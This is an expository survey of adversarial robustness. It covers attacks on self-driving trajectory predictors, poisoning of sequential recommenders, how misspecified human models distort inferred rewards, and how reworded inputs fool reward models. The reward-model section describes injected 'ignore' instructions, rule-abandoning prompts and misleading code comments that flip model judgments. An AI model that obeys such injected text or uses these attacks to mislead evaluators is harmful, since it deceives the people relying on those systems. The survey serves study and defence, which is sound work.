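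Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argued in *AdvDO* that these limits were too loose. Positions half a second apart give a poor estimate of acceleration, because moving one of them forward by 1 metre changes the estimate by 8 metres per second squared. The nuScenes data include apparent accelerations above 20 metres per second squared, while a top sports car manages about 10. Limits taken from the data therefore allow paths that no car could drive.

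Their attack doesn't move the positions directly. It changes the car's acceleration a and the curvature κ of its steering, then computes the path that follows from them:

next speed = v + a·Δt

next heading = θ + v·κ·Δt

next position = position + v·(cos θ, sin θ)·Δt

Here v is the current speed, θ the heading and Δt a short time step. If the controls a and κ stay within the limits of a real car, the resulting path should be drivable. The attack first fills in a dense path through the recorded positions so that Δt can be small. It then uses projected gradient descent to find the controls that cause the largest prediction error. Penalties keep the path within about 1 metre of the original and away from other vehicles.

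The table gives the average error of AgentFormer, a leading prediction model at the time, when it also had a map of the road. The "earlier attack" is a version of the one by Zhang, Hu and colleagues.

| Attack | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m |
| Earlier attack, limits taken from the data | 2.34 m |
| Earlier attack, limits of a real car | 1.88 m |
| AdvDO, present position and speed unchanged | 2.23 m |
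| AdvDO, present position and speed free to change | 3.39 m |

Under realistic limits, the earlier attack had almost no effect, much as synonym attacks lost most of their success under stricter checks. But AdvDO found drivable paths that had a much larger effect. Its strongest version raised the average error by 85% for this model and by 70% to 73% for the other three models in the study. Cao, Xiao and colleagues put the increase across their general measures at more than 50%. Five licensed drivers reviewed 50 of the altered paths and judged, on average, that about two broke traffic rules.

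Some of that 85% increase in error may not come from misjudged intent. The strongest version of the attack can move the car's present position by up to a metre, but the study still compares the prediction with the path in the original recording. A real driver in the shifted position might well have taken a different path. When the attack did not change the car's present position or speed, the error rose by only 22%.

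The researchers then simulated a self-driving car in 150 recorded scenes under attack, with two planners. When the car followed a six-second plan without revising it, it collided in 26 scenes with one planner and 10 with the other. When it replanned every half second, the numbers fell to 12 and 7. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and couldn't brake or swerve to avoid the car, so real traffic might avoid some of these collisions.

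A less dramatic outcome is needless braking. In one of Zhang, Hu and colleagues' scenes, a car in the next lane strays by up to half a metre over three seconds while continuing straight ahead. The car's predicted path shifts left by an average of 1.27 metres, compared with 0.18 metres without the attack, and looks like a lane change. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system, the car behind would brake at 12 metres per second squared, harder than its software normally permits. The researchers reproduced the attack on Apollo itself in a driving simulator.

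### Misread manoeuvres and the access they require

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, tried to make a model misread a specific manoeuvre. They counted a false turn or lane change if the predicted path shifted sideways by more than 2 metres on average, and false braking or acceleration if it shifted by more than 3 metres along the road. City lanes are usually less than 4 metres wide, so a 2-metre shift can put the predicted path in the wrong lane. Both criteria measure only distance, because the models in the study don't output labels such as "turning left".

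The attack does not need the model's gradients. It starts from a heavily altered path that already produces the false prediction, then moves step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that still produce that prediction. In one scene, the difference from the original fell from 9.48 metres to 1.20 metres after 24 queries and 0.29 metres after 2,007.

On the nuScenes and Apolloscape datasets, the attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against models given only the vehicles' movements, and in 41% against a model also given a map. The altered paths stayed within 0.45 metres of the originals by the study's measure. A map probably helps because the attacker can't change it by driving differently. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that adding a map lowered one model's error by 22% on ordinary paths and by 31% under attack.

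Li and colleagues present the method in *DTP-Attack* as practical because it only has to query the model. But a driver can't query a passing car's model a thousand times. They would need a copy of that model, or a similar one, and a good forecast of the surrounding traffic to work out the path before driving it. AdvDO assumes even more, because its attacker must know the model's internals and the true future path of every vehicle in the scene. The tests in *DTP-Attack* used stored data, so no one had to steer a car along the resulting path.

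An attacker may not need the exact model, though. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues computed altered paths for one model and tried them on another, about 90% still increased the error. On Apolloscape, an attack on a single prediction raised the average error by 239%, but one that had to mislead every prediction for three seconds raised it by only 142%. A planner that waits for several consistent predictions before reacting might therefore be harder to fool, but it would respond later to a real lane change.

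### Training a predictor on altered paths

Adversarial training is difficult for trajectory prediction models because many of them use random draws to generate several possible futures. This randomness obscures the gradient used to compute attacks, as it did in some image defences that were later broken. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the random draw with its average value while computing the attack. They also trained on both altered and unaltered paths, discouraged the model from encoding the two very differently, and added realistic artificial paths to the training data.

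When attacks changed paths by up to half a metre, retraining cut AgentFormer's average error from 5.09 to 2.73 metres, or 46%. Its error on unaltered paths rose from 1.86 to 1.91 metres, or about 3%. Ordinary adversarial training did worse, with errors of 3.81 metres under attack and 2.52 metres on unaltered paths. In a simulation with a planner, the original model led to 10 collisions under attack and the retrained one to none.

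These figures aren't directly comparable with AdvDO's. At a limit of 1 metre, the attack in this study raised AgentFormer's error to 8.57 metres, while AdvDO's strongest attack raised it to 3.39 metres. The difference is likely because this study limits only how far each position moves and doesn't require a drivable path. The retrained model therefore faced changes that probably had a larger effect than a real driver could cause, and its gain against drivable paths could be larger or smaller than 46%. The study also scores only the best of five predicted paths, which is generous because a planner has no way to identify the right one in advance.

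Another approach is to detect the attack. Acceleration tends to change often in altered paths, and a simple rule based on this caught 88% of them in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' tests. The rule also flagged 27% of normal paths, since ordinary drivers sometimes brake and accelerate unevenly.

Ordinary driving can also be hard to predict. Without any attack, the average error in that study was 31% higher in scenes with strong acceleration or braking, such as turns at junctions and stops at a line. A driver's intention matters most at these moments, and none of the three models anticipated it well. These difficult scenes still came from a familiar dataset, and a city with different roads or driving habits could cause further errors.

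### Altered histories in recommenders

Suppose a recommender's records show that someone has chosen between crime films (A) and comedies (B) 100 times, picking A 60 times and B 40 times. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these choices best when the gap between the two scores is

ln(60/40) = 0.41

Now someone changes 11 of the A records to B. The counts become 49 and 51, and the estimate becomes ln(49/51) = −0.04, which indicates a slight preference for comedies even though the person's taste has not changed.

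The choice of records matters a great deal. Altering 11 records at random would change about 6.6 from A to B and 4.4 from B to A, lowering the estimate only to about 0.31. Erasing the preference would take around 50 random changes.

Replacing a record is also more effective than adding one, because it lowers A's total by one and raises B's by one. Reversing the sign only by adding records would take 21 new choices of B, making the totals 60 for A and 61 for B. This can easily happen without an attacker. If a relative borrows the account and watches 21 comedies, the history looks the same as if the owner's taste had changed. Even an unaltered history gives the right answer only if the formula correctly describes how people choose.

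Real recommenders often use the order of the choices too. They learn from many users' histories which item tends to come next, so false entries in some histories can affect recommendations to everyone. In *Potent but Stealthy*, Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested this with an attack called CREAT. It replaces a few entries in some users' histories with an item the attacker wants to promote, and the developer unknowingly trains the recommender on the altered data. This attack changes what the model learns, unlike the attacks on the spellers and path predictors, which came after training.

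A separate program learns by trial and error which entries to replace. It earns a reward for putting the target among items very unlike it, so that the recommender learns to connect the target with many different tastes. The program loses reward if the recommender's internal representation of the altered history differs too much from that of the original, which helps keep the changes inconspicuous.

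The researchers used two recommenders, NARM and BERT4Rec, with two sets of film ratings from MovieLens and one set of Amazon data on beauty products. The table gives the share of users whose top ten recommendations included the target item.

| Dataset and recommender | No attack | Best earlier attack | CREAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NARM | 1.7% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 1.3% | 10.7% | 14.9% |
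| MovieLens-20M, NARM | 2.2% | 22.1% | 30.4% |
| MovieLens-20M, BERT4Rec | 0.5% | 24.3% | 26.3% |
| Amazon Beauty, NARM | 0.3% | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Amazon Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.0% | 1.1% | 26.0% |

Su and colleagues report that their attack beat earlier ones by over 20% on every measure, but its lead was only 8% for BERT4Rec on MovieLens-20M. The closest earlier attack in that test simply adds fake histories that mix the target film with popular ones. A sophisticated method is therefore not always necessary, although fake histories may be easier to spot.

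These targets were items of medium popularity. Items that users rarely chose never appeared in the top ten without the attack, but with it they appeared there for between 1% and 20% of users. A seller would probably care most about these rarely chosen items, since popular products need less help.

The study measures how often the target item is recommended, not whether users want it, and some might. But when the recommender was trained on genuine histories, it showed the item to at most about 2% of users, so most of the additional recommendations probably reflect the false entries rather than anyone's taste. The attack also lowered the recommender's overall accuracy less than earlier attacks did, so an operator who monitors only accuracy could miss it.

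The attacker needs to know the recommender's design and training objective, or build a close imitation of the recommender, and must be able to change real users' records before the next round of training. The experiments used only stored data. On a live platform, users would respond to the new recommendations, and their clicks would become training data. The false preference could grow stronger if many people tried the promoted item out of curiosity, while later training might weaken it if they ignored the item.

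## When does a small error about how users behave become a large error about what they want?

A recommender built on wrong assumptions about how people choose can infer the wrong preferences from a completely accurate viewing history. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a form of goal inference. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and looks for behaviour that maximises the total. IRL looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

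If the software that makes this inference, called the learner, assumed perfect choices, a single slip could lead it to reject the right answer. Most methods therefore assume noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but any action can happen:

P(action a in situation s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ < 1 for every step of delay. The number β controls how reliably the person picks the best action, and at β = 0 the choice is random. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry, so reward models for language rely on a similar assumption.

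People deviate systematically from this formula. They overvalue the near future, overestimate their control over chance events and overlook options. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some misspecification will always remain, because removing it would require a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour, and such an account would settle many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. It is therefore important to know how much error a given misspecification causes in the inferred preferences.

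### A default option

Suppose an app offers two delivery options, A and B, and preselects A. A user values B one unit above A, but the default adds 1.4 units to A, perhaps because switching takes effort. This gives A a net advantage of 0.4, so with β = 1 the user chooses it σ(0.4), or about 60%, of the time. A learner that ignores the default infers from this share that the user prefers A by 0.4. More data would only narrow the estimate around this wrong value.

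The inferred preference is off by exactly the 1.4 units that the learner left out, so the error is no larger than the mistake that caused it. But a small change in the default's value can still flip the ranking. If the default were worth 0.9 units, the user would choose A about 48% of the time and the learner would correctly rank B first. At 1.1 units, the user would choose A about 52% of the time and the learner would wrongly rank A first.

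A small error about behavior becomes a large error about preferences when users almost always choose the same option. If option A's share of choices rises from 50% to 50.5%, the inferred preference for A moves by 0.02 units, but if it rises from 99% to 99.5%, the inferred preference moves by 0.70. Someone who almost always chooses A reveals little about how strongly they prefer it, so a slight error about how often they choose another option by mistake has a large effect on the estimate.

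### How a tiny error can mislead completely

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of behaviour guarantees a nearly correct reward. Their learner picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely. They measure the behavioural model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one. It is zero if the two match.

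Their Theorem 2 is a negative result for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Take any dataset, any assumed model and any small number ε. There is a possible pattern of human behaviour whose divergence from the assumed model is below ε in every situation and for every reward, yet

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ · (largest squared distance between any two allowed rewards)

θ* denotes the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. The factor of ½ seems slightly too high, because if the parameter lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. But an error of that size is still very large, and it doesn't shrink as ε does.

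The proof places a very narrow interval around each action in the dataset. It uses a true reward far from the one the learner will infer, and assumes that a person with that reward is unusually likely to choose actions in those intervals. Because the intervals are so narrow, this tendency hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. But the learner's data contains only actions inside the intervals, and its model of the person doesn't include the tendency.

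Hong and colleagues give an example in which an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes the person's preferences. People with θ near 0 mostly prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The dataset contains one action, exactly 1, so the learner infers that θ is close to 1. θ is actually close to 0, but the person gives a tiny region around 1 a billion times its usual weight. If that region is a trillionth wide, the person acts in it less than 0.1% of the time.

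The result is worrying for the same reason an adversarial image is: a change that is tiny overall does great damage in the right place. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly on the observed actions and the result allows the data to be very unrepresentative. In the example, 1 is the person's single most likely action, but the person almost never takes it. A few hundred ordinary actions from the same person would mostly fall outside the quirk's region and point towards the true reward.

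### When the error stays in proportion

Theorem 3 gives a guarantee for better-behaved cases:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

The average on the left is over datasets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over situations the person meets. The guarantee requires both the real and the assumed behaviour to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against those parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Each action is then evidence for one region of possible rewards.

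If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Reducing the divergence to a quarter would halve that limit on the typical error. But if c is only 0.01, the limit on the squared error rises to 2, which may be too loose to be useful. The Bradley-Terry model has the same weakness as in the 99% example, because its curvature falls from 0.25 when two options are equally good to less than 0.01 when one leads by 5 units.

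Hong and colleagues found that log-concavity can fail even on a three-by-three grid. The assumption sounds natural, because someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. On the grid, however, moving up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, and it is the best move if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Seeing the person move up is therefore evidence for both low and high values of θ, and a small error in the learner's model of the person could lead it to infer the wrong one.

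They also derived limits for particular biases. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in that factor, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500. That limit is far too loose to be a useful guarantee, so the experiments matter more than the formula here.

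Hong and colleagues first simulated people crossing a small grid towards a goal, with lava to avoid and a less valuable stopping point on the way. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some people underestimated that risk and others were short-sighted, but the learner assumed they were all noisily rational and had correct beliefs. It had to infer one number, the value of the goal. The error in that number grew at most linearly with the divergence, so small divergences produced small errors.

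The results were similar in the video game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from how a simulated pilot flew. Some pilots misjudged the effect of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

The researchers then collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained one imitation model on all the flights and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they shifted the learner's assumptions from near-perfect play towards this imitation model, the error in the inferred position fell without sudden jumps.

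That is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner's model of human behaviour improved because the right answer was mixed into it, whereas a researcher's successive guesses could be wrong in different ways. The imitation model also averaged over ten people, apparently members of the researchers' own laboratory, and the learner had to infer only one number in every experiment.

### Options the person never considered

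A learner also has to assume which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

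The researchers tested such mistakes on simulated routes across grids with lava, running 24 trials for each kind of mistake. The simulated person picked the best route from the ones they considered. The learner inferred what the person wanted using the noisy-rationality formula, but with a different list of routes. Regret was the reward lost by acting on this inference instead of the one the learner would have made with the right list.

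| How the learner's list differed from the person's | Best route | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some routes | On both lists | 0.04 |
| Added extra routes | On both lists | −0.04 |
| Left out some and added others | On both lists | −0.001 |
| Added extra routes | Only on the learner's list | 0.228 |
| Left out some and added others | Only on the learner's list | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The average in the last row is high because a few failures were extreme, with a maximum of 24.7.

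In one such case, the person had considered only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list of the person's options left out the rejected route but included several routes that were shorter and had less lava than the chosen one. By the person's real preferences, the chosen route was the worst on that list, so the learner inferred that the person wanted a long route with lava. When the list included the rejected route, the learner correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but it still inferred that they liked long routes.

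When the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the two lists turns a loss into an equal gain. If both arrangements are equally likely, the losses and gains average exactly zero, even though individual inferences can be badly wrong. The slightly negative averages therefore don't mean that ignorance is useful.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of a large list, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. A large list wouldn't help the peanut shopper, though, since the robot's mistake was to include a pack the shopper hadn't seen. An online shop could make the same mistake by treating products as rejected even if the customer never scrolled down to them.

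### When a known bias helps

If a bias is known, the learner can correct for it. In the delivery example, subtracting the default's effect of 1.4 units from the apparent preference of 0.4 would recover the true preference for B. Even a rough estimate of 1.0 for that effect would put B ahead by 0.6.

A learner can sometimes infer what a person wants more accurately when that person is biased than when they are rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from perfect rationality in small random environments and gave the learner the correct model of each. With enough data, seven of the eight led to better inferences than fully rational behaviour did, at least at some strengths of the bias.

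Noise in people's choices is the simplest example. A perfectly rational person who prefers B always picks it, whether they value it 0.1 units more than the alternative or 10 units more. A noisy chooser picks B about 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so their choices show how strongly they prefer B as well as which option they prefer.

Short-sightedness can have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging in traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, they merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, and the learner did no better than chance (25%). A driver who planned only three steps ahead and strongly preferred speed overtook by going off the road. With three-step planning, the learner's score was equivalent to assigning the correct preferences a probability of about 50%.

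These gains depend on an accurate model of the bias. When the learner treated people's biases as random errors, its conclusions could be worse than the beliefs it started with. In one grid, a short-sighted person headed for a small nearby reward because the larger one was beyond their planning horizon. The learner inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much to them as the distant one.

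In many cases, assuming the right type of bias worked better than assuming noisy rationality, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong. However, the experiments used only simulated people, each with a single known bias. A real user may have several biases at once, and researchers would have no independent record of that user's true reward to check the inferred reward against.

### Later theory is more pessimistic

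In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured errors by the distance between reward parameters. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the parameters greatly but leaves the ranking of every possible course of behaviour unchanged, while rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 are close together but imply opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate also object that Theorem 3 assumes a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely true in practice, and that Hong and colleagues left open how often strong log-concavity holds.

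Their own measure compares how two rewards rank all courses of behaviour. A distance of 0 means that the rankings are identical, 1 means that they are opposite, and about 0.5 means that the rewards are roughly unrelated. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, or about how actions change the world, no guarantee can place the inferred reward closer than 0.5 to the true one. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so a learner will rarely have the exact value. A wrong value of β is harmless, because it only makes all the inferred rewards larger or smaller.

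Small errors in the observed behaviour itself can be even worse, and may lead the learner to infer nearly the opposite ranking. For example, someone may be almost indifferent between A and B. If they prefer A by 0.01 units, they choose A 50.25% of the time, and if they prefer B by the same amount, they choose A 49.75% of the time. The learner can easily confuse the two preferences, though in this case acting on the wrong one would leave the person only very slightly worse off.

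More surprisingly, a small change in the discount factor can greatly change what an inferred reward function favours. Suppose the function includes a bonus of 90 for entering a room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty counts as 90 at the moment of entry and cancels the bonus. The two terms then have no effect on behaviour, so behaviour provides no evidence for or against them. But with a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty counts as 95, and entering the room appears to lose 5 units. If both terms were a hundred times larger, they would still cancel at 0.9, but the apparent loss at 0.95 would be 500 units.

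This helps reconcile the two sets of results, because the learner in the grid experiments could adjust only the value of the goal and so could not add hidden terms like these. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the allowed rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. Their analysis also considers the worst case, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. A learner that favours simple rewards would be unlikely to add a large bonus and a matching penalty. Neither paper tests how often a large neural network would do so.

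### A good fit in the old environment

Developers often infer a reward from a person's behaviour instead of copying the behaviour because they want a system to act well in situations the person never faced. But a reward can fit every observed choice and still be wrong in those situations.

In the delivery app, the learner predicts the user's choices perfectly while A remains the default. If the developer then preselects B, the 1.4 units move to B and add to the user's real preference, so the user chooses B about 92% of the time. The learner doesn't account for defaults, so it still predicts 40% for B. Testing it on more data from the original screen would not reveal this error.

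Even with a correct model of behaviour, a learner can be badly wrong about what a person wants. Skalse and Abate show that if the person is noisily rational and the learner has enough data, the inferred reward will rank all courses of behaviour correctly in the environment where it was learned. But several rewards usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a commuter's bus might be early half the time and late half the time, and their decision to take it might depend only on the average value of the trip. That decision fits a reward of +10 for being early and −10 for being late, but it fits the reverse equally well, because both average to zero. If a new timetable makes the bus always late, the trip is worth −10 under the first reward and +10 under the second.

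Their theorems extend this to any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small. Some rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well will rank courses of behaviour in almost exactly opposite ways in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect what happens next. However, large errors after small changes again require large hidden terms.

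Behaviour from more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. From the original screen alone, a learner that allows for a possible default effect can't separate it from the user's preference, because there are two unknowns and only one equation. In that equation, the default effect minus the preference for B is 0.4. The 92% share after the switch gives a second equation, in which the default effect plus the preference for B is 2.4. Solving them gives 1.4 for the default effect and 1.0 for the preference. This works only if the default effect is equally strong on both screens and the user's preference hasn't changed in the meantime.

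## How well do reward models judge reworded inputs and unfamiliar data?

Reward models are easier to test than goal inference, because a test set can record which of two responses is better. The standard test set is RewardBench, released in 2024. Each of its 2,985 items pairs a prompt with a better and a worse response, and a model gets the item right if it scores the better response higher. The leading models soon reached 95% or more.

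A score that high could come from good judgment or from patterns specific to that test set. Rewording the items helps separate the two, since a model that judges content should mostly make the same judgments when only the wording changes.

### The same comparison in different words

For *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench items. Some use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and both responses. Others imitate ordinary noise, including typos, paraphrases by a language model, and errors from converting text to speech and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

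The ten tested models ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven were ordinary reward models with about 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three were generative, meaning that a language model with 8 or 70 billion parameters reads both responses and picks one.

The table shows four of the ten, all from openly available families. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the transformation, and guessing would score 50%. The starting accuracy varies because each transformation applies only to certain items.

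| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around everything | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 79% → 77% | 95% → 95% |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
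| Better response quoted in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 79% → 64% | 95% → 81% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments (code) | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

The mathematics result reveals a flaw in RewardBench. In every mathematics item, the correct solution puts its final answer in a typeset box and the wrong solution puts it after the heading "# Answer", so a model could score well by favoring the boxed answer. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward 8B fell from just above 95% to 73%, the largest drop among the ten models. The other nine ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 19. Across all ten, scores for correct solutions tended to drop and scores for wrong ones to rise. Even Skywork-Reward 8B was not relying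 on format alone, since 73% is still well above chance.

Size gave no reliable protection. Nor did the generative design, since all three generative models also lost accuracy on paraphrases and misleading comments.

The transformations changed the ranking of reward models, unlike the ranking of image classifiers on new ImageNet photographs, which did not change. The ordinary reward model with the best accuracy on unaltered items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, so a developer who picks the leader on RewardBench may not get the most accurate model for real inputs. Some transformations hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores a lot, which could make training unstable if a policy learns from the scores themselves.

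### Which changes should leave the ranking alone?

The drops are not all equally damning, because the transformations differ in how surely they preserve what the user wants.

Look-alike characters are the clearest case. This transformation replaces, for example, a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. A reader sees no difference, so even the score should not change, yet accuracy fell to between 53% and 63% in the four models above. The format swap is nearly as clear. Someone who asks for the size of an angle wants the right number, and putting a box around a wrong number doesn't make it more useful. If the user had asked for a particular format, a different score might be fair, but the correct solution should still score higher.

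The misleading comments were "# bad" after each line of the working program and "# good" after each line of the faulty one. Neither comment affects what the program does. A reviewer might mark down the working program for its odd comments, but would be unlikely to recommend the faulty one. When both programs had the "# bad" comments, eight of the ten models changed by 7 points or less, so the damage came mainly from the contrast between the two comments.

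Adding typos to both responses, or putting quotation marks around both, should usually not change which one is better. But a random error can ruin a short answer. In one example, the user asks for two animals that live in the ocean, and the better response is "Dolphin and shark." Converting it to speech and back produces "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer clearly names two animals.

The results on paraphrases are uncertain for a similar reason. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of paraphrases by hand and found them reasonable, but they do not guarantee that the paraphrases preserve the original meaning. A fluent paraphrase might also fix the clumsy writing that made one response worse, in which case a smaller gap between the responses, or even a tie, would be correct. The 8 to 16 points that most of the models lost on paraphrases therefore probably overstate their mistakes, though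 it's hard to say by how much.

The safety items instead test whether a model applies the developer's policy. In one, a user asks for their roofer's passport number, and a refusal ranks above a reply that supplies it. The transformation surrounds the question with a long text telling the assistant to abandon its rules, but the user still wants the number. The refusal is better because of the policy, so a model that switches to the other reply has failed to apply the policy but may have read the user's intent correctly. One 70-billion-parameter generative model fell from 91% to 8% on one of these texts, while the two Skywork-Critic models lost at most 3 points on any of the four.

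The cipher tests are the least informative. In these tests, the prompt is in code and comes with an explanation of how to decode it. One code shifts each letter by two places, but the printed explanation gives the shift as 13, so a low score on that test may only mean that the instructions were wrong.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a prompt x, a response y with human rating s, and a paraphrase ỹ of that response, the loss is

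(r(x, y) − s)² + α·(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here r is the model's score. The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalizes the model for scoring the two versions differently. They set α to 10.

The penalty can make the model's scores more consistent but somewhat less accurate. Suppose the human rating is 4, and the model scores the original 3.8 and the paraphrase 3.3. The ordinary error contributes 0.04 and the penalty contributes 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, for a total of 2.54. If the model scored both versions 3.5, the total would fall to 0.25, even though the original's score would be further from the human rating.

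That happened in practice. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with adding the paraphrases as extra training examples. Each cell gives accuracy on original and on altered items.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard (subtler differences) | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
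| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning (code and mathematics) | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On Chat, the penalty cut the accuracy drop from 15.3 to 7.9 points. Of that 7.4-point improvement, 4.3 points came from better accuracy on altered items and 3.1 from worse accuracy on the originals. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on altered items is the better guide to quality, because quirks of the test set may inflate the original score. That is plausible for Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning, where accuracy on altered items rose. On Safety, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but accuracy fell on altered items as well as originals, so the model got worse by either measure. This may be because the training data included no dedicated safety examples.

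The benefit extended beyond paraphrases. On Chat, the average drop under all the other transformations shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points, although the model had never trained on typos, ciphers or misleading instructions.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the robust model was more useful by having a language model write 64 responses to each prompt and each reward model pick one. Llama 3 70B, used as an automatic judge, chose the robust model's picks over the ordinary model's in up to 59% of cases. It had also written the paraphrases, so its biases may have affected both the training and the results. When the researchers compared only pairs of responses of nearly equal length, the robust model won 52% to 58% of the time, on samples of 100 to 250. The 52% figure is compatible with no difference between the models.

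### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

Reward models in use also receive unfamiliar kinds of prompts and responses. In their 2023 translation experiment, LeVine and colleagues found that foreign-language responses hurt the model's performance more than foreign-language prompts did. They also measured whether the model's confidence remained reliable.

The model's confidence in a verdict is the Bradley-Terry probability of the response it ranks first. To calculate calibration error, a tester sorts the verdicts into ten bands by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages these differences, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. If a band contains 100 verdicts with an average confidence of 80% and 60 are right, its error is 20 percentage points.

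| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translated responses made the confidence less reliable, while calibration improved slightly when only the prompts were translated.

Translation changes the text in a single step, so LeVine and colleagues also damaged the English text gradually by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. As they damaged more of the responses, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. With heavier damage, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on ordinary English. Better calibration doesn't show that the model is useful, because a model that chooses between two gibberish responses with 50% confidence and is right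 half the time is perfectly calibrated but no better than chance. LeVine and colleagues also point out that it's unclear whether the original human ranking still applies to badly damaged text.

Mild shifts are more dangerous than severe ones because the text still looks familiar enough for the model to be confident. The translated responses were a mild shift, affecting the model about as much as damaging 15% of the words.

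Replacing the prompts with completely random ones reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected, even though the original prompts were the texts being summarised. A model that can still rank summaries without those texts must be relying partly on general qualities such as fluency or length. Those qualities are reasonable guides to what most people like, but they are weak evidence of whether a response does what a particular user asked.

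They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone:

unfamiliarity = −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses, so low scores count as a sign of unfamiliarity. Given one translated and one ordinary item, this measure would identify the translated item 73% of the time if the responses were translated and 63% of the time if the prompt was, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is probably weak partly because Bradley-Terry training constrains only the gap between scores, so their overall level may carry little information.

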